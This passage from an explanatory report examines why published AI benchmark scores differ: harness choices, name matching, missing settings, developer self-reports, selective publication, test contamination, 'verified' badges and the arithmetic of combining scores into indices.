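| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also acts as a scaffold by preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

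The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different levels of reasoning effort. When the levels match, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

An earlier experiment with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helps explain why the harness affects scores so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history instead raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC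 Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should test models with the same settings as its products, since those best match real use. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it applies the same conditions to all providers, and because ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. Both are reasonable ways to test a model, but they measure different things. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels.

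Some sources repeated scores without naming the harness used. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but does not name the harness in that sentence. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including TNW's own, then compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score came from the Standard harness.

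That comparison gives a gain of 92 points. When both models use the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points, so about 40% of the apparent gain came from changing the harness. The gain would also be large if both models had better memory. If Sol's 38.3% on the public games carried over to the other set, Astra would lead by about 62 points. The lead might be larger, because Sol scored lower on the other set than on the public games when both were run with the Standard harness.

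### Matching names, versions and measures

Anyone combining results from different sources must first decide which ones are for the same model. One source may write "gpt-4", another "gpt-4-0613" and a third "OpenAI GPT-4". *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that matches model names for a large public collection of results. The software ignores capitalization and punctuation, looks each name up in a list of known aliases and removes a few common endings. If it finds no match, it keeps the original name and flags it for human review.

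The researchers checked 200 names of each kind by hand. The software had handled 98.3% of model names correctly, 86.7% of metric names and only 77.4% of benchmark names. A result needs all three to be right, which would happen for about 66% of combinations if the errors were independent (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). The share of individual results with all three right may be higher, since frequent names are probably easier to match than rare ones.

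Correct matching can also remove information that readers need. The software groups quantized copies of a model with the original, although the copies may perform differently. It also files the November 2024 version of GPT-4o under "GPT-4o" and keeps the date in a separate field, so anyone who drops that field can no longer tell one version from another.

Benchmarks and indices also change versions, so an index score quoted without a version number is hard to compare with any other. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and corrected FrontierMath sets as separate benchmarks in the ECI, which keeps their scores apart. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index soon after Astra's launch, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations.

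Two scores for the same measure may not be comparable if evaluators calculated them differently. Perplexity, for example, describes how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. Evaluators add up the model's prediction errors, divide by the length of the text and raise e to that power. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B when they count length in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and 8.79 when they count it in words, although the total prediction error is the same. A model with a token-based perplexity of 7 would predict the text worse than Llama-2-7B, but it would look better if compared with Llama-2-7B's word-based score.

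Readers can also mistake estimates for test results. Artificial Analysis may show an estimated index score on a model's page while its own evaluation is pending. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who keeps an online gallery of language models, copies the estimate in such cases, and his method notes for November 2, 2026 still allow this. Other collectors, including Every Eval Ever, import scores from the company's data feed. If the feed doesn't clearly label an estimate, it looks like a test result in every later table. Artificial Analysis' *API Documentation (Free API)* refers users to separate documentation for the feed, and it is unconfirmed whether the feed now marks estimates as clearly as the website does. Users of the feed can check a new model's score against its page on the site.

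### How Every Eval Ever stores a result

Every Eval Ever addresses several of these problems by storing the circumstances of a test with its score. Each record covers one run and has its own random identifier. It includes where the result came from, how the testers accessed the model, and whether a lower score is better. It can also link to a file with the model's individual answers.

Contributors rarely know all these details, so most fields are optional. If the temperature is unknown, the record leaves it out instead of assuming a default. But the conversion software fills some other gaps. For logs from lm-evaluation-harness, it infers the platform or software that ran the model from the model's type. If an answer in such a log has no numerical grade, the software enters a score of 0 and marks it wrong. A researcher who recalculated accuracy from those entries would count ungraded answers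 as failures, much like the ungraded airline episodes on HAL.

Conflicting results can both be recorded. Both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B are valid records, and each names its harness. If someone submitted a third score without naming the harness, the software would accept the record with a warning and leave the harness field empty. The maintainers can ask contributors for more details or mark a record as disputed, but they don't decide which of two sound runs is right.

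Nobody may alter a record once the repository has accepted it. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one receives a pointer to its replacement. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a short reason, so that others can still reproduce analyses that used it. Batzner and colleagues call this procedure a proposal, because nobody had yet disputed any contributed data. Anyone who averages all the records without removing duplicates and replaced entries may count a run twice or include a result its contributor has withdrawn.

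Detailed records can sometimes show why two runs disagree. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the grades item by item with HELM's published records.

- On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the grades agreed, which fits the randomness in the models' answers.
- On Entity-Matching, the two runs had used different examples despite following the same instructions, because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows.
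- On a test of synthetic reasoning, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced text and scored slightly higher.

Without the individual answers, Pythia's score of zero would look like a failure of reasoning. But the cause of a discrepancy was not always clear from the records, particularly when they lacked details of how the model was hosted.

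### The Evaluation Cards audit

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues examined how people report AI test results. They combined records from Every Eval Ever with information about models and with benchmark descriptions that another program generates from published documents. The combined data covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organizations, though the abstract gives 101,843 results. English-language benchmarks and the largest, most advanced models are overrepresented.

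The audit calculates four indicators, which the researchers call signals. Three apply to a single combination of model, benchmark and metric, and the fourth applies to a whole benchmark.

The audit's reproducibility check flags a combination if any required setting is missing. Ordinary tests require the temperature and the maximum answer length. Agent tests also require the harness, the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run. Of 50,461 combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required setting. The maximum length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%. No agent test in the collection recorded a plan or limits.

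The 96.5% figure measures gaps in documentation, not how many scores are wrong or how many tests are impossible to repeat. A developer may have published the temperature in a technical report from which a collector copied only the score. Providers also differ in which settings they let users choose, so some evaluators may have had no temperature to report. But when two scores differ and a setting is missing, readers cannot rule out that setting as the cause. A result can also pass the check and still be hard to reproduce, since the check does not cover the hardware or the starting value for random choices.

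The figure for how often the temperature is reported also depends on how one counts. Batzner and colleagues found 23%, giving every reporting format equal weight. In the audit, which gives each combination equal weight, only about 6% include the temperature. The collections differ, but large sources with sparse records would also lower the audit's figure.

Developers' own reports contained less detail than independent ones. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the independent testers' records included 16.6% of them on average. This comparison is fairer than one across the whole collection because the models and benchmarks are the same on both sides. Differences in how collectors copied the two kinds of result could still explain part of the gap.

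The audit checks each benchmark for 28 items of information, such as its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. Each item counts as 1 if present, 0 if missing, or a fraction if only some of its parts are present. The average is the benchmark's completeness score. The median score was 10.7%, equivalent to three items out of 28.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are thinly documented, but the median documentation score reflects the collection more than the benchmarks. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from the other program. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. Since two-thirds of all the benchmarks had no description, the median fell near the lower value. Some of the benchmarks without a description may have good documentation that the program had not yet processed.

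The audit records whether a result comes from the developer or someone else, and whether more than one party has reported it. It also lists the benchmark's known risks, without turning them into a score. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, but for 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Readers of this collection therefore have nothing to compare most published scores with. The collection is incomplete, so the figure does not prove that nobody else ran the test. The figure also depends on name matching. If two organizations test the same model but the software fails to recognize that their names for the benchmark match, each result appears to be the only one.

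**Comparability.** The audit flags a disagreement when the scores for a combination differ by more than 5% of the metric's range:

(highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05

For percentages, the threshold is a difference of 5 points. The audit applies it separately to scores from one party's different setups and to scores from different parties. Among the 181 groups in which several organizations had reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) exceeded the threshold.

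Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure for the same disagreements. Only 7.2% of model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party (about 65 of 900) contained a flagged difference. But at most 181 of those pairs can have had scores from several organizations on the same metric, so most could not have been flagged. One likely reason is that the software treats differently named metrics as separate. For instance, HELM's accuracy measure for MMLU-Pro has its own name, so the software does not treat it as plain accuracy.

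The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagreed, but it comes from a small part of the collection, and probably an unusual one, since people do not choose at random which models to retest. Disagreement was also much rarer on MMLU-Pro, a harder and widely used successor to MMLU, where the audit flagged six of the 166 models with results from at least two organizations.

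Scores can be flagged even if nobody made a mistake. Epoch AI's scores of 74% and 80% for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond would exceed the threshold, although chance could explain the difference. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, a 4-point difference would not be flagged even if it had a systematic cause. Groups with more reporters are also more likely to exceed the threshold, because each new score can widen the range but cannot narrow it.

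Some flagged pairs of scores may be for different models. In the audit's MMLU-Pro example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact, an organization that runs AI evaluations, reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the name alone does not identify which one each organization tested.

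## Self-reported, selected and leaked results

Most scores in the Evaluation Cards collection are each reported by only one party. When that party is the developer, readers have only the company's word for how well its model did. Developers know better than anyone how to get good answers from their models, but they also benefit from high scores.

### Eight developers' scores, tested again

Epoch AI compared eight published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results. For each developer, it chose the best model it had tested and took the developer's score from release papers, blog posts and model documentation. Mistral had published no GPQA result for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third-party score that Mistral endorsed. The last column gives the standard error of Epoch AI's score, in percentage points.

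| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

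For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error. All the results were between −1 and 1, and significance at the 5% level would have required a result above 1.96 or below −1.96. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The eight models are in the same order in both columns, so a buyer who relied on the published scores would have ranked them correctly.

The test could easily miss a small exaggeration, though. A difference had to exceed 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 to count as significant. If a developer overstated its model's score by 3 points and Epoch AI's standard error were 2.7 points, the difference would exceed the significance threshold of 5.3 points only about one time in five.

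Even that is probably too optimistic. Most of the standard error comes from the small number of questions, and the developers presumably used the same 198. If those questions happen to suit a model, both scores rise and the difference barely changes. A 3-point exaggeration would then show up as a difference of about 3 points nearly every time, which the test would almost never detect. Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would be far more sensitive, but developers seldom publish theirs.

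Excluding Mistral, whose score came from a third party, six of the seven remaining developers reported higher scores than Epoch AI measured. Across all seven, reported scores averaged 1.1 points higher. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the seven would favor the developer about 6% of the time, so this is only a hint of slight overstatement.

The comparison is better evidence against large exaggerations. The ten-point gap that Epoch AI found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than three standard errors and would have failed the test. But Epoch AI checked only one model per developer on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond. Any outsider can download and run that benchmark, so a company that inflated its score by ten points would risk exposure within days.

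Most FrontierMath problems are private, so outsiders cannot run the benchmark. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, while other models solved about 2%. Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

OpenAI and Epoch AI tested o3 under different conditions. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI also let the model compute for longer, and it said it had since tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. Its December chart included a lower score for o3, close to the one Epoch AI later found, so OpenAI may well have reported its test accurately. But anyone who read the 25% as a forecast of the released model's score overestimated it by a factor of two and a half.

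### The best of many runs

A developer can publish a score that is too high without altering a single answer. Suppose that a team trains N variants of a model, all equally good, and tests each of them once. Each result is the true score μ plus some luck, which has a standard deviation of σ. If the team publishes only the highest result, its expected value is

E[highest score] = μ + c_N × σ

Here c_N is the average maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. It grows slowly, so most of the benefit comes from the first few variants.

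For a model that scores 85% on GPQA Diamond, σ is about 2.5 points, so the best of ten equally good variants will score 1.54 × 2.5 = 3.85 points too high on average. If the previous model's score came from a single test, the new model will seem to have gained nearly 4 points without being any better. If the developer also picked the previous score from ten variants, the two errors cancel on average. Selection therefore distorts a reported gain when the developer searches harder for a good result with one model than with the other.

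The full 4 points depend on each variant having its own luck. Variants that answer the same questions share some of it, because an easy set of questions helps them all. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the excess shrinks to

c_N × σ × √(1 − ρ)

With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, that is 2.7 points.

Developers can publish inflated scores without bad intentions. They routinely save many versions of a model during training and release the one that tests best. This is a sensible way to choose a version, but publishing the score used to choose it is a mistake. Testing the chosen version again, on questions that played no part in the choice, would give an unbiased result.

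Companies can also select which benchmarks to report. Suppose a company tests its old and new models on twenty benchmarks and the new one is no better. The new model will still score higher on about ten of them by luck, and the company can fill a launch announcement with correct scores from those ten.

Readers then have to guess the missing scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares India's language models with the top models worldwide. Agarwal and Jain, who work at the Unique Identification Authority of India, a government body, ran no tests themselves. Of the seven benchmarks they looked at for general knowledge and reasoning, only three had published scores for both an Indian model and one of the world's leading models.

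Sarvam-105B, the strongest Indian model in the comparison, had reported scores of 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The leading developers no longer publish scores on either benchmark, because their models score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools allowed, Sarvam-105B scored 11.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. A reader who saw only the first two scores would have thought Sarvam-105B was close to the best models in the world.

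Agarwal and Jain also looked at the twelve organizations that the Indian government supports to build such models, and found no published scores for nine of them in the areas surveyed. They point out that a developer may not have run a test, may have withheld a bad result, or may have built something the benchmark doesn't suit. Counting a missing score as zero would understate what these organizations can do, while leaving it out rewards developers that hide bad results. The accurate entry is "unknown", which makes a national comparison much less conclusive than a full table would suggest.

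### Llama 4 and the Arena

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. That rating put the model in second place, but it was for what Meta called an "experimental chat version", which gave long, cheerful answers full of emoji and was never released. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

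LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves.

Best-of-N luck cannot explain a fall of thirty places. The two variants differed, and voters preferred the first. Meta had reported an accurate rating for one model under another model's name. On GPQA Diamond, however, Meta's claim for Maverick was within one standard error of Epoch AI's result, so a developer's figures can be sound on one benchmark and misleading on another.

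Rumors also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said this was "simply not true". In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

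LeCun's account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because picking a variant for each benchmark is different from training on the questions, though it can be just as misleading. If one variant scores 80% on conversation and 50% on programming, and another scores 60% and 70%, a table of the best results shows 80% and 70%, although neither variant achieves both. LeCun was senior enough to know what had happened, but he did not run the team that built Llama 4, and he had left to start a company with a rival approach to AI. His account fits what happened on LMArena but is uncorroborated for the other benchmarks.

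Later in April 2025, a team from several universities and Cohere, itself a language model developer, published an audit of LMArena using data on 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers. They mainly objected that a few large companies could test many variants privately and then publish only the best one's rating. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release.

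With 27 equally good variants, c_N is about 2.0. If each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high, which can raise a model several places near the top of the table. To check the effect of chance, the auditors submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, and their ratings differed by 17 points.

The auditors also objected to how LMArena shared its data. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the votes and prompts, while 83 models with downloadable parameters had together received less than a third. Companies can train on this data, and in the auditors' experiment, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when Arena data made up most of the training mix.

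LMArena replied that any provider may submit as many variants as it likes, and that testing more often than rivals is not unfair to them. It considered the effect of luck small because visitors keep voting after a model's release, and the new votes correct a score that started high by chance. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as the judge, so a gain there may not carry over to human votes.

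The reply about luck is right as long as votes after release come to outnumber the earlier ones and the model on the site is the one people can use. It doesn't help readers who see the rating on launch day, when newspapers print it. More votes also can't correct for real differences between variants. If a company tries 27 styles of answer and keeps the one visitors like best, the model's rating will stay high. The model really is more popular with Arena's visitors, but that may have little to do with whether it can solve harder problems.

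### Leaked questions

Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's questions or answers before the test. It usually happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include benchmark questions posted in papers, code repositories and discussion forums. A developer may also deliberately train on practice problems that happen to resemble the test. Epoch AI advises particular caution with MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because many developers have tuned their models on similar mathematics.

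A simple formula shows how much leaked questions can add. Suppose that a model would solve a share p of new questions, that a share k of the benchmark has leaked, and that the model gets a share r of the leaked questions right. Its score is

s = (1 − k) × p + k × r

A model that solves 60% of new questions and 95% of leaked ones will score 67% if a fifth of the benchmark has leaked. If the previous model came out before the leak, the extra 7 points look like progress.

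Contamination is hard to prove. The most direct method is to search the training data for the questions, but usually only the developer has that data, and a plain text search misses translations and paraphrases. Outsiders can give a model the first half of a question and check whether it produces the rest word for word. A perfect completion is strong evidence that the question was in the training data, but a failed one proves little because a model can have memorized the answer without being able to reproduce the question.

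Another approach is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. This measures what readers care about, but it needs many questions. In the example above, the model would score about 67% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones. With 198 questions in each set, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points, so a 7-point drop could easily be due to chance. The new questions may also be harder, which would lower the score even for a model trained on neither set.

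EVMbench shows how little it helps to guard only the test itself. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published the benchmark in February 2026. It measures whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Most of the 120 flaws came from public security audits, so the testers cut off the agents' internet access to stop them from looking up the audit reports.

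OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts, then examined the benchmark and pointed out that the audits dated from 2024 to mid-2025, and that the leading models' training data extended to about the same time. The models could therefore have seen the audit reports in training, before their internet access was cut off. OpenZeppelin also judged that at least four of the flaws listed as highly serious were not real vulnerabilities, so an agent could earn credit for repeating an auditor's mistake.

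Overlapping dates show that the models could have seen the answers, not that they used them, so OpenZeppelin's finding doesn't establish how many points to subtract. But it does make an EVMbench score weaker evidence that an agent can find flaws nobody has yet described, which is what a bank or a regulator would want to know. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells human expertise in the same work, but anyone can check the dates. The evidence is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems.

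Benchmark makers can keep their questions private to prevent leaks. Epoch AI publishes logs of FrontierMath runs only for ten public problems. GPQA Diamond's questions are already public, so Epoch AI makes visitors prove they are human before reading those logs, to keep programs that collect training data from picking up the answers. Keeping questions private protects well against accidental exposure, but less well against people who have a legitimate reason to see them. As FrontierMath's funder, OpenAI had access to many of its problems and solutions when it announced o3's score. Epoch AI said at the time that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, which outsiders could not verify.

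Testing a model can also expose the questions. Unless the evaluator runs the model on its own computers, every question passes through the servers of the developer or a hosting company. A contract can forbid that company from keeping the questions, but the evaluator has to trust it to comply. Secrecy makes errors harder to find as well. Thousands of people have been able to read MMLU and complain about its answer keys, but few could do this for FrontierMath, and many of its errors went unnoticed for more than a year.

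Some benchmark makers avoid this problem by regularly writing new questions and publishing the old ones. Outsiders can then check the old questions for mistakes, and no model can have been trained on the latest set. But the sets differ in difficulty, so a higher score on this year's questions may only mean that they are easier.

### What "verified" means on Hugging Face

Readers would not have to take a developer's word for a score if a neutral party ran each test. Hugging Face offers something close to this in Community Evals, its system of leaderboards. Each benchmark's page automatically collects the scores stored with models on the site, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026). A score's file needs to name only the benchmark, the task and the result. A source link and notes on the test setup are optional.

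Hugging Face gives a score a "verified" badge only if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service, with the Inspect harness, and received a valid digital token there. A "community" badge marks a proposed score that nobody has yet merged into the model's main files.

Blanco (2026), in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*, reports that the Korean AI company VIDRAFT counted these badges on October 22, 2026. VIDRAFT found 49 official benchmarks, 44 of which had results. Those 44 held 1,108 scores from 102 organizations, and none of the scores was verified.

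So eight months after the system opened, nobody with a score in these tables had successfully used the verification route. That doesn't show how many of the scores are wrong. Some may come from independent testers who used other computers, since anyone can propose a score for any model. But the tables don't record who ran each test, and a link to an outside page doesn't prove that an independent tester ran it.

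VIDRAFT has a stake in these tables because, under the name FINAL-Bench, it held first place on 11 of the 44 leaderboards. A month earlier, it had publicized five first places for its model Darwin-180B-RSI on leaderboards that Hugging Face officially recognized (이, 2026, *비드래프트 '다윈-180B-RSI', 허깅페이스 5개 벤치마크 1위*, ZDNet Korea). The recognition applies to the benchmarks, not to the scores on them, and by VIDRAFT's own count Hugging Face had verified none of the company's scores.

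That admission counts in VIDRAFT's favor. The company also reports a more flattering statistic, that all 11 of its own leading scores had notes on how it had run the test, compared with 17 of the other 33 leading scores. Readers can check these figures themselves, because Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains how to download the same tables.

Several of VIDRAFT's leads are too small to be meaningful. On MMLU-Pro, Blanco reports 88.12% for VIDRAFT and 88.00% for the best rival, a difference of about 14 questions out of 12,032. The standard error of that difference is 0.42 points, more than three times the lead. On GPQA Diamond, VIDRAFT led by 94.44% to 93.50%, or about two questions. Its leads on two other benchmarks were less than 0.1 points.

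Scores on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school students, also depend on how answers are counted. VIDRAFT's model scored 100%, but it answered each problem 16 times and only its most common answer counted. Its single answers averaged 98.75%. The best rival scored 97.7%. If that was also an average over single answers, voting accounted for more than half of VIDRAFT's lead. Majority voting is a legitimate way to use a model, and VIDRAFT disclosed it in its notes, but a table with one column of scores doesn't show whether a result came from voting or a single attempt.

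A verified badge would show only that a particular evaluation took place on Hugging Face's computers. A developer could still run ten variants there and publish the best, or test a model that had seen the questions during training.

"Verified" has a weaker meaning on Evaluation Cards. Its *Get a verified checkmark* promises a tick to any organization that submits results through the organization's official Hugging Face account. The tick confirms who sent the numbers, but nobody has to run the test again. A developer's unchecked score for its own model can therefore be "verified" on Evaluation Cards but not on Hugging Face.

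## How many scores are combined into one index

Even if every score in a table is accurate, someone who wants a single ranking still has to decide how to combine the columns. That decision can change which model comes first. Suppose that models X and Y have taken two tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Raw mean | Rescaled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 40 | 65 | 0.69 |
| Model Y | 80 | 48 | 64 | 0.78 |

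X has the higher raw mean. The last column rescales each test first, so that the lowest recorded score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If all models have scored between 50 and 95 on Test 1, X gets (90 − 50)/45 = 0.89 and Y gets 0.67. If they have scored between 30 and 50 on Test 2, X gets (40 − 30)/20 = 0.50 and Y gets 0.90. Y now has the higher mean, 0.78 to X's 0.69.

Rescaling divides points on Test 1 by 45 and points on Test 2 by 20, which has the same effect as raising Test 2's weight from half to 69%. X leads by 10 points on Test 1 and trails by 8 on Test 2, so X comes first whenever Test 1 has more than 8/18 of the weight, or 44%.

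Either answer can be reasonable, depending on why scores on Test 2 are close together. If the test is hard and progress on it is slow, an 8-point lead there may be the greater achievement. But if the test measures little except luck, rescaling magnifies differences that are mostly due to chance.

Rescaling to the observed range also makes the result depend on other models' scores. Suppose somebody tests a weak model that scores 50 on Test 1 and 5 on Test 2. Both ranges are then 45 points wide, and X moves back ahead of Y, 0.83 to 0.81.

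### Weighted means

A weighted mean multiplies each score s by a weight w and adds up the results:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights add up to 1

Artificial Analysis uses this method for its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 on October 27 with these weights:

| Category | Evaluations and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
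| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Each of the four categories counts for a quarter of the index score. Raschka's gallery also lists category scores, and those for Mistral Large 4 are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Their average is 26.05, and the official index score is 26.0.

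A weighted mean of plain percentages is easy to follow, and readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own. Artificial Analysis itself uses different weights in its indices for particular professions. Its index for finance and accounting gives 30% of the weight to knowledge work with tools and 25% to business knowledge, based on how often each ability comes up in that field's tasks. With this kind of mean, a model's index value also stays the same when other models are added to the table.

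The method assumes that a percentage point is worth the same anywhere on a test. A model that improves from 20% to 30% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, gains one index point, and so does a model that improves from 85% to 95%. A strong result on one test can also make up for a weak result on another.

A test's effect on the ranking depends on both its published weight and how far apart the models' scores are. If the top models score within 2 points of each other on a test with 15% of the weight, that test can change the index gap between any two of them by at most 0.3 points.

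Small changes in the weights matter at the top of the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Opus led by 4 points on HLE-Diamond, and Astra led by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Moving ten percentage points of weight from HLE-Diamond to Terminal-Bench-Science would cut Opus's lead by 0.8 points. Six different models came first on at least one of the nine evaluations, so a buyer could reasonably choose any of the six, depending on the task.

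A weighted mean also requires a score on every test. When Raschka updated his gallery on November 2, only 15 of the 87 models with a page on Artificial Analysis had a total for version 5.

### Ranks and win rates

Ranking the models on each test and then averaging the ranks avoids the question of what a point is worth. A win rate does nearly the same by counting the share of opponents that a model beats. Stanford's HELM made the method well known among language model researchers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, apply it to results that developers reported for 117 models on 158 benchmarks. Leaving aside an adjustment that they make for each benchmark, their formula is

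win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (number of comparisons)

where a model has one comparison with every other model on every test it took.

An index based on ranks can combine percentages with measures in other units, such as perplexity or cost, but it ignores the size of a lead. VIDRAFT's lead of 0.12 points on MMLU-Pro, which is well within the range of chance, would count as much as a lead of 30 points.

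A model's average rank also depends on which other models are tested. Suppose X beats Y on three tests out of five and Y beats X on the other two. X has the better average rank, 1.4 to Y's 1.6. Then a third model, Z, comes last on the three tests X won and between Y and X on the two Y won. Y now ranks ahead of X, because X's average has worsened to 1.8 while Y's is still 1.6, even though neither model's scores have changed.

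| | Rank on tests 1–3 | Rank on tests 4–5 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, without Z | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Y, without Z | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| X, with Z | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Y, with Z | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

X was ahead of Y before Z was added and is behind afterwards, although nobody retested X or Y. Z is worse than Y on all five tests, so nobody would have a reason to choose it. Win rates show the same reversal, with X staying at 60% while Y rises from 40% to 70%.

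Changing the formula can't fully solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that also applies here if we treat tests as voters and models as candidates. With three or more models, no rule for turning the tests' rankings into an overall ranking can always satisfy three modest conditions:

- If every test ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
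- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- No single test decides the whole ranking.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied this theorem to AI benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They also studied existing collections of tests, including ones that average scores, and found that the more the tests in a collection disagree about which models are better, the more its overall ranking shifts after changes that shouldn't affect it. This is a problem for index makers, who usually want varied tests.

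In *What Are the Best Systems?*, Colombo and colleagues (2022) argued that averages mislead when scores are on different scales, and they proposed combining ranks instead. In experiments with more than 270,000 scores, their method was more robust than averaging and led to different conclusions about which systems were best. Using ranks avoids the problem of mismatched scales, but the result can still depend on which systems are compared.

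Missing results cause trouble for win rates too. A model that took only a few tests, against weak opponents, can have a very high win rate. Zhu and colleagues respond by lowering the win rates of models with few results. They multiply each win rate by

(ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + N))^¼

where n is the number of benchmarks with a result for the model and N is the number available. A model with results on 20 of 157 benchmarks keeps 88% of its win rate, and one with results on 80 keeps 97%. The correction works in a sensible direction, but it ignores how strong the opponents were, and nothing in the data dictates the fourth root.

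### Pairwise ratings

The Bradley-Terry model takes the strength of opponents into account. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often one beats the other. On the scale that chess players use, the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

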